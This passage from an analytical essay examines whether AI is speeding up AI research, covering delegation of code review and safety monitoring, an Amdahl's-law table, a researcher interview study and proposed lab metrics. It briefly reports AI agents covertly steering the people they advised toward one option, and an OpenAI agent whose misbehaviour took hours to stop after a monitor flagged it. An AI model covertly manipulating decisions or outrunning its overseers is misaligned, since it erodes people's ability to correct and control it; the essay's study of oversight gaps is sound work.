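That would help reconcile the October report with an interview the following month. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI building them alone. AI could be a major factor in this sense without making progress any faster. The article also credits AI with a faster release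 schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them more each year. An interview is also weaker evidence than an index, because chief executives rarely understate their own company's progress.

Other forecasters have given Anthropic's acceleration more weight. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in its November 2026 update, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If the estimate behind the update is METR's, the forecast isn't separate evidence of acceleration.

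### Human review and further delegation

Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code and only review it. It warns that human review will slow AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude produces it. An engineer who used to spend a tenth of the week reviewing code would need four-fifths of the week to read eight times as much at the same pace.

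Automated review reduces this burden. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. But it missed the rest, and a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may overlook that model's mistakes.

Safety monitoring has shifted much further from people to automated systems. Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50. If each record took five minutes to read, reading all the flagged ones would take more than 200 full-time staff. Only one or two in every thousand records are flagged, so reading every record would take at least 100,000 people. Human review hasn't become a bottleneck because the company has mostly stopped relying on it.

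Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expect competition to push companies to delegate review, and then decisions, to AI. They argue from Amdahl's law that each further step a company hands over speeds up the process more than the last, because the remaining human steps take up a growing share of the time.

Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person one day, and AI needs a twentieth of a day for any step it takes over. The table shows how long the project takes as AI takes over more steps, and how much each additional step speeds it up. The first case is a project with only these steps, and the second also needs a five-day training run.

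| Steps handed to AI | Days without training run | Speed-up from latest step | Days with training run | Speed-up from latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.10× | 14.1 | 1.07× |
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.18× | 10.3 | 1.09× |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.7× | 6.5 | 1.15× |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.9× | 5.5 | 1.17× |

Pistillo and colleagues are right that the gains keep growing, but they are much smaller when a project includes a training run. Removing the last person almost triples the speed of the project without a run, but makes the project with one only 17% faster. The pressure to delegate therefore depends on how much of the loop is spent waiting for people and how much is spent on computation.

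Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Without that wait, a session would finish at most five times faster. Research as a whole would speed up less, because researchers can do other work while a session waits, and some sessions presumably stay open when nobody needs them anymore.

People can effectively delegate decisions to AI even when they formally make those decisions themselves. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, AI agents covertly favoured one of several options, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. A company could require human approval and lose most of the benefit of that approval, while still being delayed by it. People can also be slow to act after they notice a problem. When one of OpenAI's agents misbehaved, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look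 at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Human review that a company keeps for safety causes a delay that better software can't fix, just as a required waiting period does. The company can remove the delay only by trusting its agents more.

### What AI researchers expect to limit progress

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking about the path to automated AI research and possible obstacles to it. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025.

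Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones. One researcher at an AI company called human time a very important constraint that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

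The study's list of constraints has no entry for tools, protocols or training software. This counts somewhat against the infrastructure claim, since people who run experiments every day should notice if their tools hold them back. But they may have thought of slow tools as part of a shortage of compute, or as a nuisance they would soon fix. People also tend to answer open questions with the limits their field already discusses.

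The interview numbers can't support a much stronger conclusion. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. They found participants through papers on the topic, conference workshops and personal contacts, so people interested in self-improving AI were probably overrepresented. A single author sorted the answers into themes. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, and a researcher who now manages dozens of agents might worry more about review or coordination.

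### Measurements that would separate the limits

None of these companies has published data that separate infrastructure from the other limits on progress. If a lab's engineers wrote eight times as much code but its models improved only twice as fast, the shortfall could be due to slow tools, a lack of chips, a review backlog or poorly chosen experiments, and the published figures would look the same in each case.

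Better measurements are on the way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how a company divides its compute, and how it splits its research budget between capital and labour. It also suggests randomised trials comparing people working with and without AI. OpenAI already tracks researchers' time, the number of experiments, lines of code and an index of model capabilities in *Research acceleration* (2026). In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of work AI does, the oversight of agents and the use of compute.

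Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long people take to review and fix a flagged problem, and how much compute agents can use without asking anyone. They want separate figures for each kind of research task. An average of 26% could hide a line of research in which AI already leads every step.

These proposals cover people and chips better than they cover tools. To fill that gap, a lab could follow a sample of ideas from the first note to the finished model and record each wait and its cause. The lab would then need to change one thing at a time, because a long wait doesn't always delay progress.

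| Possible limit | What to record | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Time lost to start-up, crashes and slow tools | Better software on the same chips |
| Research compute | Time in the queue while chips do useful work | More chips with the same software |
| Human review | Time from a finished change to its approval | More reviewers, or automatic approval of low-risk changes |
| Judgement | Share of experiments that lead to a lasting improvement | People and AI choosing from the same list of experiments |

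In a hypothetical lab, an idea takes 20 days to reach the model: 2 for coding, 3 for start-up and crashes, 6 in the queue for chips, 5 for computation and 4 for review. Perfect tools would save at most the 3 days of start-up and crashes, making the process 1.18 times as fast, while unlimited chips would remove the queue and make it at least 1.4 times as fast. If the lab removed both the queue and the wait for review, 10 days would remain, and saving the same 3 days would then make the process 1.4 times as fast. A lab would therefore have to repeat the measurement every few months, since infrastructure could become the main limit after AI had removed the others.

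The lab should judge the result by counting improvements that still work in a full-sized model. Counting code or experiments wouldn't be enough, because either can increase while progress stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues also propose assigning the extra chips at random. Otherwise, the best teams could get most of them, which would make chips look more valuable than they are.

Companies may not want to publish such data because it would show rivals where to invest. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its own risk assessment teams', who could check the measurements without releasing the details. METR's experience shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. Besides the redactions, Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety dropped out of the assessment midway.
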